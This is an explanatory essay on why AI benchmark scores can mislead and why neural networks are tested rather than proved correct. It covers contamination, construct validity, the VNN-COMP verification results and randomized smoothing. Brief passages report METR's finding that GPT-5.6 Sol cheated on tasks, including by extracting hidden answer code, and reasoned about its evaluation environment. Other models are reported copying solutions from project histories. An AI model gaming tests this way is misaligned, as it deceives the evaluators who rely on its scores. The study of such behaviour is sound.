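Astra's score depended more on the harness than on reasoning effort. With effort set to "none" in the Provider Adapter, it scored 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

ARC Prize considers both results legitimate because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it, which is closer to what a paying customer would get. OpenAI naturally prefers the conditions that suit its products, but it reasonably argues that a generic harness can make a model seem less capable because the set-up doesn't retain information.

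Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's comparable score was 62.7%. That is still a large improvement, although some of it may reflect better note-taking, since ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

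### Does cheating count as success?

The research group METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success. But the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

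The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

Each way of scoring attempts in which a model cheats has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success measures how well the model can get a passing grade by any means. Leaving these attempts out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to its estimate.

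METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI supplied those other scores and had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR also observed the model reasoning about the evaluation environment, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than in ordinary use.

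### Broken questions

A benchmark can also mark correct answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the unfixed code, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests.

Three experts checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI released it in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check, limited to 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw, in 35.5%, was a test that required details of one particular solution. One such test imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix fails if it uses another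 name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't requested.

OpenAI picked problems that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of those 82 would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which left very little room for the score to reflect real improvement.

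OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then retracted the recommendation after auditing it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The reviewers found overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading instructions, and tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

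The best pass rate on these 731 tasks was already 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The engineers considered only 482 of the tasks sound, so a model with that pass rate must have passed at least 105 that they considered broken. Weak tests can't explain all of these, because the engineers named weak tests as the main problem in only about 69 tasks. On at least 36 others, the model must have passed tests that the engineers thought too strict, or met requirements that the instructions left out or got wrong. It may have guessed well or remembered the original solution, or the engineers may have been too harsh. In any case, the flaws in this benchmark can raise a score as well as lower it.

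FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, had errors too. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version of June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of problems and kept 338 of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores rose after the correction while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to a summary in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. If so, the faulty version was a poor measure of how many problems a model could solve but a reasonable guide to which model was better, much like the old ImageNet test set.

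### Leaked questions

Developers train language models on vast amounts of text from the internet, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. This is usually called contamination. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to a share m of the questions and can solve a share a of the rest by itself. Then

score = m + (1 − m) × a.

If a model has memorized the answers to 20% of the questions and scores 78%, it can solve only 72.5% of the rest. The tester sees the score but usually has no way of knowing how many answers the model memorized.

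Researchers can look for leakage by testing what a model can recite. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the full details of each SWE-bench Verified problem, including its official fix, and had it question three other models for up to 15 turns each. Another model graded how much the three models revealed. For the most serious cases, a further check confirmed that GPT-5's questions hadn't revealed the answer. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix word for word. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also recalled the fixes for some problems.

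These replies are strong evidence that the models saw those problems in training, but they don't show how many points the models gained from it. A model might recite a fix it could have written anyway, and seeing an answer in training might help a model even if it can't recite that answer.

Suspiciously, GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a note that Django, the software in question, might have added this parameter around version 4.1. The model therefore had information from outside the task that helped it pass.

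A tester can also write new questions in the same style and see whether the score falls. Models do significantly worse on new questions resembling GSM8K, and Bean and colleagues think leakage is the likely reason. That conclusion requires the new questions to be as hard as the originals, which is difficult to arrange.

To prevent leakage, designers can keep some questions private. They can also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in the benchmark's files so that developers can find and exclude them from training data. Neither measure stops a model from finding answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

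### From "78% on this set" to "can reason"

A benchmark score may not measure what the benchmark's name suggests, even if every question is sound and none has leaked. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or personality.

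Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) apply it to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They write a justified claim as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that measurements M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply the inference I. A bigger claim needs more assumptions. The table follows the imaginary word-problem score from the bare result to the claim that the model can reason. It uses Freiesleben and Zezulka's name for each kind of inference they have named.

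| Claim | Extra assumption | Example of evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model got 78% of these problems right | The scoring is correct | Errors in the answer key |
| It would get about 78% of similar new problems right (generalization) | The problems are a large enough random sample, and the model hadn't seen them | The model can recite the answers |
| It would also do well on word problems from other sources (extrapolation) | Its methods work on other wordings and numbers | Its score falls when someone rewords the problems |
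| It is good at mathematical reasoning (conceptualization) | The problems cover what people mean by that, and nothing else explains the score | It fails at proofs, or matches problems to familiar templates |
| It can reason | Skill in mathematics goes with skill in other kinds of reasoning | It can't follow a simple legal argument |

The statistical guarantee for same-distribution testing applies only to similar new problems. Broader claims require evidence from other problems and an argument about what the words in those claims mean.

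Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They are less satisfied with treating its scores as evidence of "logical reasoning", partly because the problems also test reading comprehension and arithmetic. ARC Prize believes Astra represents meaningful progress but doesn't claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence, because the games in ARC Prize's own benchmark have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

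Low scores also need careful interpretation. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a sociology benchmark, every model predicted young people's life outcomes poorly. Some researchers wondered whether such outcomes are unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that one would first have to rule out other explanations, such as too little data or missing information about the families.

### How often do designers make the case?

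Bean's team studied how benchmark designers handle these questions, starting with 46,114 articles published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. The language model GPT-4o mini then screened out most of the irrelevant articles, leaving 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers chose 445 and answered a standard list of questions about each.

Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. In 61.2% of cases, the ability being measured combined several others, which makes a single score harder to interpret. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from readily available data sets. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over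 half (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The team checked the automatic screening on 50 articles and reported an F1 of 84%. An F1 of 84% is consistent with any recall from 72% to 100%, so the screening might have discarded anywhere from none to just over a quarter of the relevant articles. The review also gives every article equal weight and mostly leaves out benchmarks that companies publish themselves, including some of the most influential.

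### What would justify the bigger claim?

Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend a procedure from educational testing. The researcher states exactly what she wants to infer from the score, lists the conditions that would make the inference valid, collects evidence for and against each condition, and then narrows the claim to what the evidence supports. A company that wants to know whether a model can sort its customers' emails could follow these steps without much theory. It would mainly need a representative sample of emails and correct labels.

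"Reasoning" is hard to measure because people disagree about what it includes. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers should agree on a definition before they write any questions. A nomological network is a theory of how an ability relates to particular tasks and to other abilities. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the idea in 1955. In their view, a test is valid if its scores relate to other scores as the theory predicts.

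Psychologists have a theory of this kind for people. It puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning, working memory and processing speed below it, and narrow tasks such as completing number sequences at the bottom. A benchmark designer who adopted this theory would test reasoning with number sequences, logical syllogisms and planning problems. She would expect scores on these tasks to correlate strongly with each other and less strongly with scores for other abilities. If scores on a supposed reasoning test correlated as strongly with trivia recall as with syllogisms, that would be evidence against calling it a reasoning test.

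Freiesleben prefers this approach to two others. Denny Borsboom's causal account requires that the ability exist and cause the test score. Freiesleben thinks it's unclear what that would mean for a language model, since studies of models' internals have mostly explained narrow behaviours such as addition. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's approach, which Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt, requires only that the evidence support the inference. Freiesleben thinks it does too little to clarify what "reasoning" means, though he accepts that the approaches can complement each other.

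A theory of human abilities may not fit a language model. A person who can solve hard equations can almost certainly count the letters in a word, but a model that can solve them may not be able to. Freiesleben concedes that the network for language models may turn out differently. He would still begin with the human one, because users who hear that a model "can reason" will expect what they would expect of a person. Those expectations seem a good reason to test whether the human pattern holds for models, but they aren't evidence that it does.

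Statistical models can help with such tests. They treat ability as a hidden quantity and estimate it from many scores at once:

score of model i on benchmark b = difficulty term for b + weight for b × ability of i + error.

On its own, this method, called factor analysis, may find an "ability" that mostly reflects how large each model is. Researchers also use scaling laws, which predict scores from a model's size or training budget but usually ignore measurement error. It's possible to combine the two by adding a second equation:

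ability of i = constant + slope × log(size of i) + remainder for i.

The remainder then shows how much better or worse a model is than others of its size. But the equations can't show that the hidden quantity is reasoning, and calling it that still requires a theory and questions that fit that theory.

### Scores that predict one another

A model's scores on different benchmarks are closely related. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. The researchers hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the remaining data with a method they call BenchPress. Half of the predictions were within about 4.6 points of the hidden score.

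The predictions also preserved most rankings. When two models' true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, BenchPress ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time. Including closer pairs lowered this to 83.8%.

They also ran a more realistic test on 27 models, predicting each model's scores using only models released before it. With five of the new model's scores already known, the typical error was 4.83 points. Their headline result was a typical error of 3.93 points from five well-chosen benchmarks, which they selected using the same table of scores. Both figures slightly understate the error, because the calculation counts the five known scores as perfect predictions.

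Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that two underlying factors largely determine a model's scores. In the parts of the table with no gaps, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation between models. But some of those parts are tiny. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and two factors will explain a lot of the variation among any six models. The more convincing evidence is that predictions of hidden scores were most accurate with two factors and got worse with more. The first factor reflects general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The second separates coding and handling long texts from competition mathematics and searching the web.

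A model's results in mathematics and general knowledge predict its results in coding, which is good evidence that a typical benchmark measures more than the quirks of its questions. If broken tests and leaked answers were the main influence on scores, results in one subject would hardly predict results in another, unless the leaks followed the same pattern in every benchmark.

Flawed benchmarks can still register large improvements. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose 57 points in eight months, from 23.3% to 80.3%. Engineers judged 34.1% of the benchmark's tasks broken, so at least 22.9 points of the rise came from other tasks. Models might have memorized solutions to some of those tasks, but they would have to have memorized a great many to account for all 22.9 points.

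Agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence about particular abilities. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size predicts vocabulary because both increase with age. The models in the BenchPress table range from Gemma 3 1B, small enough to run on a phone, to GPT-5.5, and nearly any test of language or knowledge would separate those two. A strong correlation across such a range doesn't show that, of two models with similar overall capability, the one that scores higher on a reasoning benchmark reasons better.

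The correlations make it harder to show that a benchmark measures reasoning specifically. Freiesleben's approach requires scores on reasoning tests to correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on other tests. But all 133 benchmarks contribute fairly similar amounts to the general factor. A high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is therefore good evidence that a model is more capable than earlier ones, but much weaker evidence that it has a distinct reasoning ability.

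A benchmark can be useful even when its scores are predictable, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos don't suggest otherwise. Running it can show where a model fails and whether it has seen the questions before. A score may be most informative when it is far from its prediction. If a model scores 20 points higher on one benchmark than its other results imply, it might be unusually good at those tasks, or it might have memorized the answers. Someone will have to read its responses to find out which.

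## Why are deep learning models tested instead of proved correct?

Broken questions, leaked answers and unrepresentative samples can make a test score misleading. A mathematical proof would avoid these problems because it covers every input in a stated set, including untried ones. Formal verification means proving that a system satisfies a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. Engineers have verified some handwritten programs, including a compiler and a small operating-system kernel. Researchers can also prove narrow facts about neural networks, but nobody has proved that a chatbot's answers are true or that a self-driving car will recognize every pedestrian.

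### What a proof needs

A program that sorts a list has a short specification: the output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. To prove that the program meets it, an engineer needs a mathematical model of what each instruction does. The proof also rests on assumptions about the program's surroundings, such as that the memory works and that no other program changes the list during the sort.

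A trained network comes with most of its mathematical model, since it's a formula whose numbers are all known. The specification is usually harder. One property that researchers can write down exactly is local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular image alters its label. For an image x₀ with label c, and a limit ε on the change to each pixel, the specification is

f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other label j and every image x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i,

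where f_j(x) is the network's score for label j.

Proving that a model recognizes every pedestrian would require a formula that states which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, including one in a raincoat at dusk. We have no such formula. If we did, we could use it as the detector instead of training a network. Labelled photographs give examples of pedestrians, but they don't give a rule for unlabelled images.

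*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes an attempt to get closer to ordinary language, using small networks that classify sentences. One network has to recognize when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. The designers generated rewordings of each question, used a separate language model to convert each rewording into 30 numbers, and took the smallest box that contained the results. The specification requires the network to classify every point in the box correctly. A proof of this covers infinitely many points, but it doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, and the next user's wording may fall outside the box.

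Even a useless model can satisfy a specification. A network that labels every image "healthy" is perfectly robust, because changing the image never changes the output. The lung-disease detector that relies on the scanner's mark could also be provably robust, if the mark is so bright that small pixel changes can't hide it.

An engineer could write a better specification for that detector, stating that no change to the pixels in the corner of the image changes the diagnosis. A proof would then rule out this shortcut for the images it covers. But the engineer would first have to suspect the corner, just as a tester has to think of a subgroup before measuring results for it.

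### A proof by interval bounds

Checking a model on every possible input would prove it correct or incorrect, but there are far too many inputs. LeNet-5, an early network that reads handwritten digits, takes images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey per pixel, so it has 2⁶²⁷², or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible inputs (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020, *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*). Verification programs therefore reason about whole ranges of inputs at once.

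Most of the networks they handle use the ReLU function, relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Consider a tiny network with two inputs:

y = relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂).

Suppose x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6, x₂ is between 0.3 and 0.5, and the specification requires y to be at least 0.5. The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity:

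| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| x₁ − x₂ | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| relu(x₁ + x₂) | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| relu(x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 0.3 |
| y | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | 1.1 − 0 = 1.1 |

These few sums prove that y is between 0.4 and 1.1 for every allowed input. The exact range is 0.6 to 1.0, so the specification is true, but these bounds don't prove it because 0.4 is below 0.5. The bounds are loose because the method treats the two ReLUs as if they could vary independently. For y to equal 0.4, x₁ would have to be 0.4 in the first ReLU and 0.6 in the second.

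Splitting the problem into cases removes the slack. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second ReLU passes its input through, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is at least 0.6. If x₁ is less than x₂, the second ReLU outputs zero, so y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.7. The specification holds in both cases.

The first ReLU needed no split because its input is always positive. But each ReLU whose input could have either sign may double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases (about 2 × 10⁹⁰). A verifier can split the input ranges instead. Halving both ranges in the example produces four boxes, and interval bounds prove the specification in each. Halving the ranges of five inputs produces 32 boxes, but a small colour photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and halving all their ranges produces 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

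Better bounds reduce the need for splitting. When z is between −0.1 and 0.3, relu(z) is never above the straight line 0.75 × (z + 0.1). Substituting this line for the second ReLU gives

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75 × (x₁ − x₂ + 0.1) = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.075 ≥ 0.55,

which proves the specification with no cases at all. The improvement comes from keeping x₁ and x₂ in the formula until the end, so that neither can take two values at once. The winning program in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines this kind of bound with case splitting.

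### Reluplex and the worst case

Guy Katz and colleagues made an early advance with *Reluplex* (2017), an algorithm that extends the simplex method for solving systems of linear inequalities. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), Reluplex temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output values to be inconsistent, corrects the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits into cases only when necessary.

In the example, Reluplex would search for a counterexample, an input for which y is below 0.5. It might first ignore the ReLU rule and try x₁ = 0.4, x₂ = 0.3 and a second ReLU output of 0.3, which gives y = 0.4. But the second ReLU's input is 0.1, so its output should also be 0.1. Correcting the output raises y to 0.6. Increasing x₁ to 0.6 instead, so that the input matches the output of 0.3, also gives y = 0.6. If such repairs keep failing, the algorithm splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂, and simplex shows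 that neither case has a solution.

Katz and colleagues also proved that this kind of problem is NP-complete. In practice, this means that no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. Let A, B and C be inputs that equal 1 for true and 0 for false. Then

relu(C − A − B)

is 1 if the statement "A or B or not C" is false, and 0 if it's true. A network can add up one such term for every statement in the puzzle, so finding an input that makes the total zero means solving the puzzle. A few more ReLUs can detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. A fast method for verifying every ReLU network would therefore also solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, including many scheduling and design problems that people can encode in this form.

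Proving a property of a network is typically easier than the worst case. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four programs solved all of them. The difficulty also depends on how a network is written. Another benchmark in the competition rewrites networks to compute exactly the same function with more ReLUs whose inputs could have either sign, which makes the same fact harder to prove.

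### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers differ in whether they are sound and whether they are complete. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved, and a complete one always reaches an answer if it has enough time. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) includes a description of the verifier PyRAT in which its developers claim that it is both sound and complete for ReLU networks. Even a complete verifier can take longer than anyone will wait, so the competition sets a time limit for each problem.

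In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 specifications and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The table shows its results on seven of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters per network | Specification | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | A simulated drone remains stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box of rewordings gets the right class | 418 | 662 | 0 |
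| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice meets a rule throughout a range of flight conditions | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the label | 127 | 33 | 40 |
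| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one, several or all pixels don't alter the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which each have five inputs and 300 neurons, were also the case study for Reluplex. One of the ten rules limits the network's score for "clear of conflict" when an intruding aircraft is distant and much slower. When researchers first tried to verify these rules, running times ranged from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026, three programs solved all 186 problems within the time limit of 116 seconds per problem.

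The benchmarks have different selection rules, so the table doesn't rank kinds of network by difficulty. The CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks exclude problems that a simple method could solve. VGG-16 has by far the most parameters, but the competition included only 18 questions about it. Some of these allowed changes to only one pixel, and the size of the network matters less for such narrow questions.

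The traffic-sign results show that a network can be accurate but far from robust. Two of the three networks classify over 95% of German test images correctly. But α,β-CROWN found small changes that altered the label in 36 of 45 problems, and no program proved robustness in any of the other nine.

Transformers remain difficult to verify. The benchmark's designers made its vision transformers easier to verify by giving them only two or three layers and replacing one of the standard components, and the resulting networks are only about 60% accurate on ordinary images. Another entrant, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200 transformer problems. That claim is hard to assess because the designers had removed the images for which they could find a counterexample. Without those images, the benchmark might not reveal that a program had wrongly claimed proofs.

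*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attempts something similar for the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It tests whether tiny changes to the numbers that represent a text can alter the next token. At one size of change, the method certified 40% of the 50 samples. But the certificates are not strict proofs, because they depend on a safety factor that the researchers checked only by sampling. They also don't guarantee that the model's next paragraph is true.

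### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can make proofs easier by changing how they train a network. Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the loss function, which tends to produce networks with tight bounds. One of the 2026 benchmarks uses six networks trained this way. Its designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy here is the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved robustness.

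| Data and allowed change per pixel (out of 255) | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Networks with guarantees against larger changes are much less accurate. On the same ten classes of picture, networks trained to withstand changes of 8 levels are right less than 60% of the time.

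The undecided images also make it hard to tell which network is more robust. The true share of robust and correct answers could be between 66.0% and 72.6% in the first row, and between 60.3% and 74.6% in the second. The wide network might be more robust, but the verifier couldn't decide enough cases to show it.

Certified accuracy is an aggregate metric. A figure of 66.04% on 10,000 test images means that the program completed 6,604 proofs, each covering small changes to one image. To predict how often the network will be robust on new photographs, a developer has to treat the 10,000 images as a random sample. The prediction then has the same margin of error as one from any other test, and is just as exposed to distribution shift.

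### Guarantees from added noise

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without analysing the inside of the network, so it works at any size. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common label as the answer. Suppose the noise at each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the true probability of the most common label under this noise is p. The answer then can't change if someone alters the image by less than

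radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences.

The proof uses the overlap between the noisy copies of the original image and those of the changed image. Moving the image by a distance d shifts all its noisy copies, but most of them could also have come from the original. In the worst case, the probability of the label falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). If d is below the radius, this probability stays above one half, so the label is still the most common.

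The developer has to estimate p by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that p is at least 0.997. With σ = 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the radius is 1.37. That covers changing any single pixel value from black to white, or changing all 150,528 values in a typical ImageNet input by slightly less than one level out of 255 each.

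Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter reported in 2019 that a smoothed ImageNet classifier was correct and certified on 49% of test images for changes of size up to 0.5. Because the method relies on sampling, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and certifying an image takes many runs of the network. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not to the original network's answer. The specification is still only that small changes to an image don't change the answer.

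### Proofs about the average

Another kind of theorem, called a generalization bound, gives an upper limit on a model's error rate on new cases from the same source, the R(f) that a test set estimates. It uses the training data instead of held-out cases.

The starting point is the earlier calculation for testing many models at once, which divided a 5% risk of error equally among them. The shares don't have to be equal. Suppose someone fixes a code for describing models before seeing the data and gives a model that takes C bits to describe a share of 2⁻ᶜ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model f satisfies

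R(f) ≤ training error of f + √( (C × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ),

where n is the number of independent training examples. A model that is simple to describe and fits the training data must therefore also do well on new cases.

With a million examples and a model that compresses to 100,000 bits, the bound adds 18.6 percentage points to the training error. A network with 60 million parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes 960 million bits. The bound then adds about 1,800 points, and researchers call it vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 100% anyway.

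PAC-Bayes bounds are often tighter. They apply to a network whose parameters are drawn at random from a distribution around the trained values. They replace the term C × ln 2 with a measure of how far this distribution is from one chosen before training. If many parameter settings near the trained values work equally well, the distribution can be wide, which makes this distance smaller. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this approach to prove error rates below about 16% for small networks that sorted handwritten digits into two groups and had an error rate of about 3% on test data.

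Sanae Lotfi and colleagues published the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models in 2024, by training models that compress well. Later that year, they treated individual tokens as the data and obtained bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't prevent a mathematical guarantee. But these bounds limit a model's average error at predicting the next token in text like its training data, and a model that predicts such text well can still give a false answer to a medical question.

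Berghoff and colleagues write that a test set gives only "heuristic guarantees" and no formal statement about a model's correctness. That is right for individual answers, but Hoeffding's inequality does allow a formal statement about the model's average performance. With 10,000 fresh cases, it gives a margin of 1.4 points, far tighter than the bounds above. Generalization bounds help explain why training works and are useful when a developer has no data to spare for a test, but they don't prove more about a model's behaviour than a good test does.

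### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Researchers who study how networks work internally have tried to turn their explanations into proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, called compact proofs. A verifier program takes a model and an explanation of how it works, and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the model on a stated distribution of inputs. A good explanation should raise this minimum and make the proof quicker to compute.

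Jason Gross and colleagues tried to prove how accurate a model is in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. If each list contains four numbers and there are 64 possible numbers, a computer can run the model on all 16.8 million lists and find its exact accuracy. For lists of 20 numbers, there are more than 10³⁶ possibilities, so a proof has to work without checking every list.

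One explanation might be that the model attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. The proof can then bound the combined influence of the smaller numbers without checking every combination of them. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that this kind of understanding shortens proofs. They also found that the tightness of the guarantee can help grade an explanation, because a wrong explanation leaves more of the model's behaviour unaccounted for.

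The main obstacle in the study was "compounding structureless errors". A neat explanation describes a real model only approximately. The small deviations have no pattern that a proof can use, so the proof must allow for all of them pushing in the worst direction at once, much as the interval method allowed x₁ to be 0.4 and 0.6 together. The models studied had a single layer and lacked some standard components of larger transformers.

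The result is again a statement about average accuracy. But a compact proof could add something an ordinary test doesn't, because it is built on an explanation of how the model gets its answers. No one knows whether this works for a model that writes essays.

### Is nondeterminism the obstacle?

Since a language model's answers can vary between runs, one might conclude that it has no fixed behaviour to prove anything about.

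But much of the variation comes from deliberate random sampling, and mathematicians often prove things about random procedures. A common test for whether a large number is prime uses random choices and wrongly accepts a composite number with probability at most 1/4 per round. After 20 rounds, that probability is below one in a trillion for any composite number. Similarly, a specification for a language model could state that the probability of a certain token stays below one in a thousand for every input in a set. Randomized smoothing even depends on randomness for its guarantee.

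The rest of the variation comes mostly from rounding. Once engineers fix the order of the additions, as Thinking Machines Lab did, the model computes a single function. Alternatively, a proof can cover every order by allowing for the largest possible rounding error. In the two-input example, an error of up to 0.001 in each of the three additions and subtractions would widen the exact range of y from 0.6–1.0 to at most 0.597–1.003, and the specification would still hold. In a large network, these allowances could grow until the bounds were too wide to be useful, so rounding adds to the problem of scale.

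Rounding caused trouble in the 2026 competition. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the networks run on computers that round. The two calculations can disagree about whether an input violates a specification, though only in borderline cases. The organizers therefore checked every claimed counterexample with one fixed version of the software. If the input was allowed but the output missed the violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that reported it still got full points, but the organizers didn't penalize a rival that claimed a proof.

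Nondeterminism explains much less of the reliance on testing than missing specifications, the computation needed for proofs about large networks, and the difficulty of describing the outside world. The image classifiers in the certified-training benchmark compute fixed functions, yet the verifier failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 questions about them. Even if a car's vision network ran with perfectly repeatable arithmetic, engineers would still have no mathematical definition of a pedestrian to check it against.

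Retraining is a more serious source of variation, because a proof holds only for the exact parameters verified. Berghoff and colleagues point out that guarantees for a model that keeps learning from new data may soon be obsolete. A developer would have to repeat the verification after every update, though tests would have to be repeated too.

### The older dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists debated the value of proving programs correct long before deep learning. In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, discuss it and use the result. They expected hardly anyone to read proofs about programs, which are long and tedious, and thought a program proof would deserve little confidence without that social process.

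James Fetzer made a different objection in 1988. He argued that a proof can establish facts about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but a running program is a physical process in a machine. In his view, we can only learn by observation whether the machine behaves as the proof assumes, so no proof can guarantee what will happen when the program runs.

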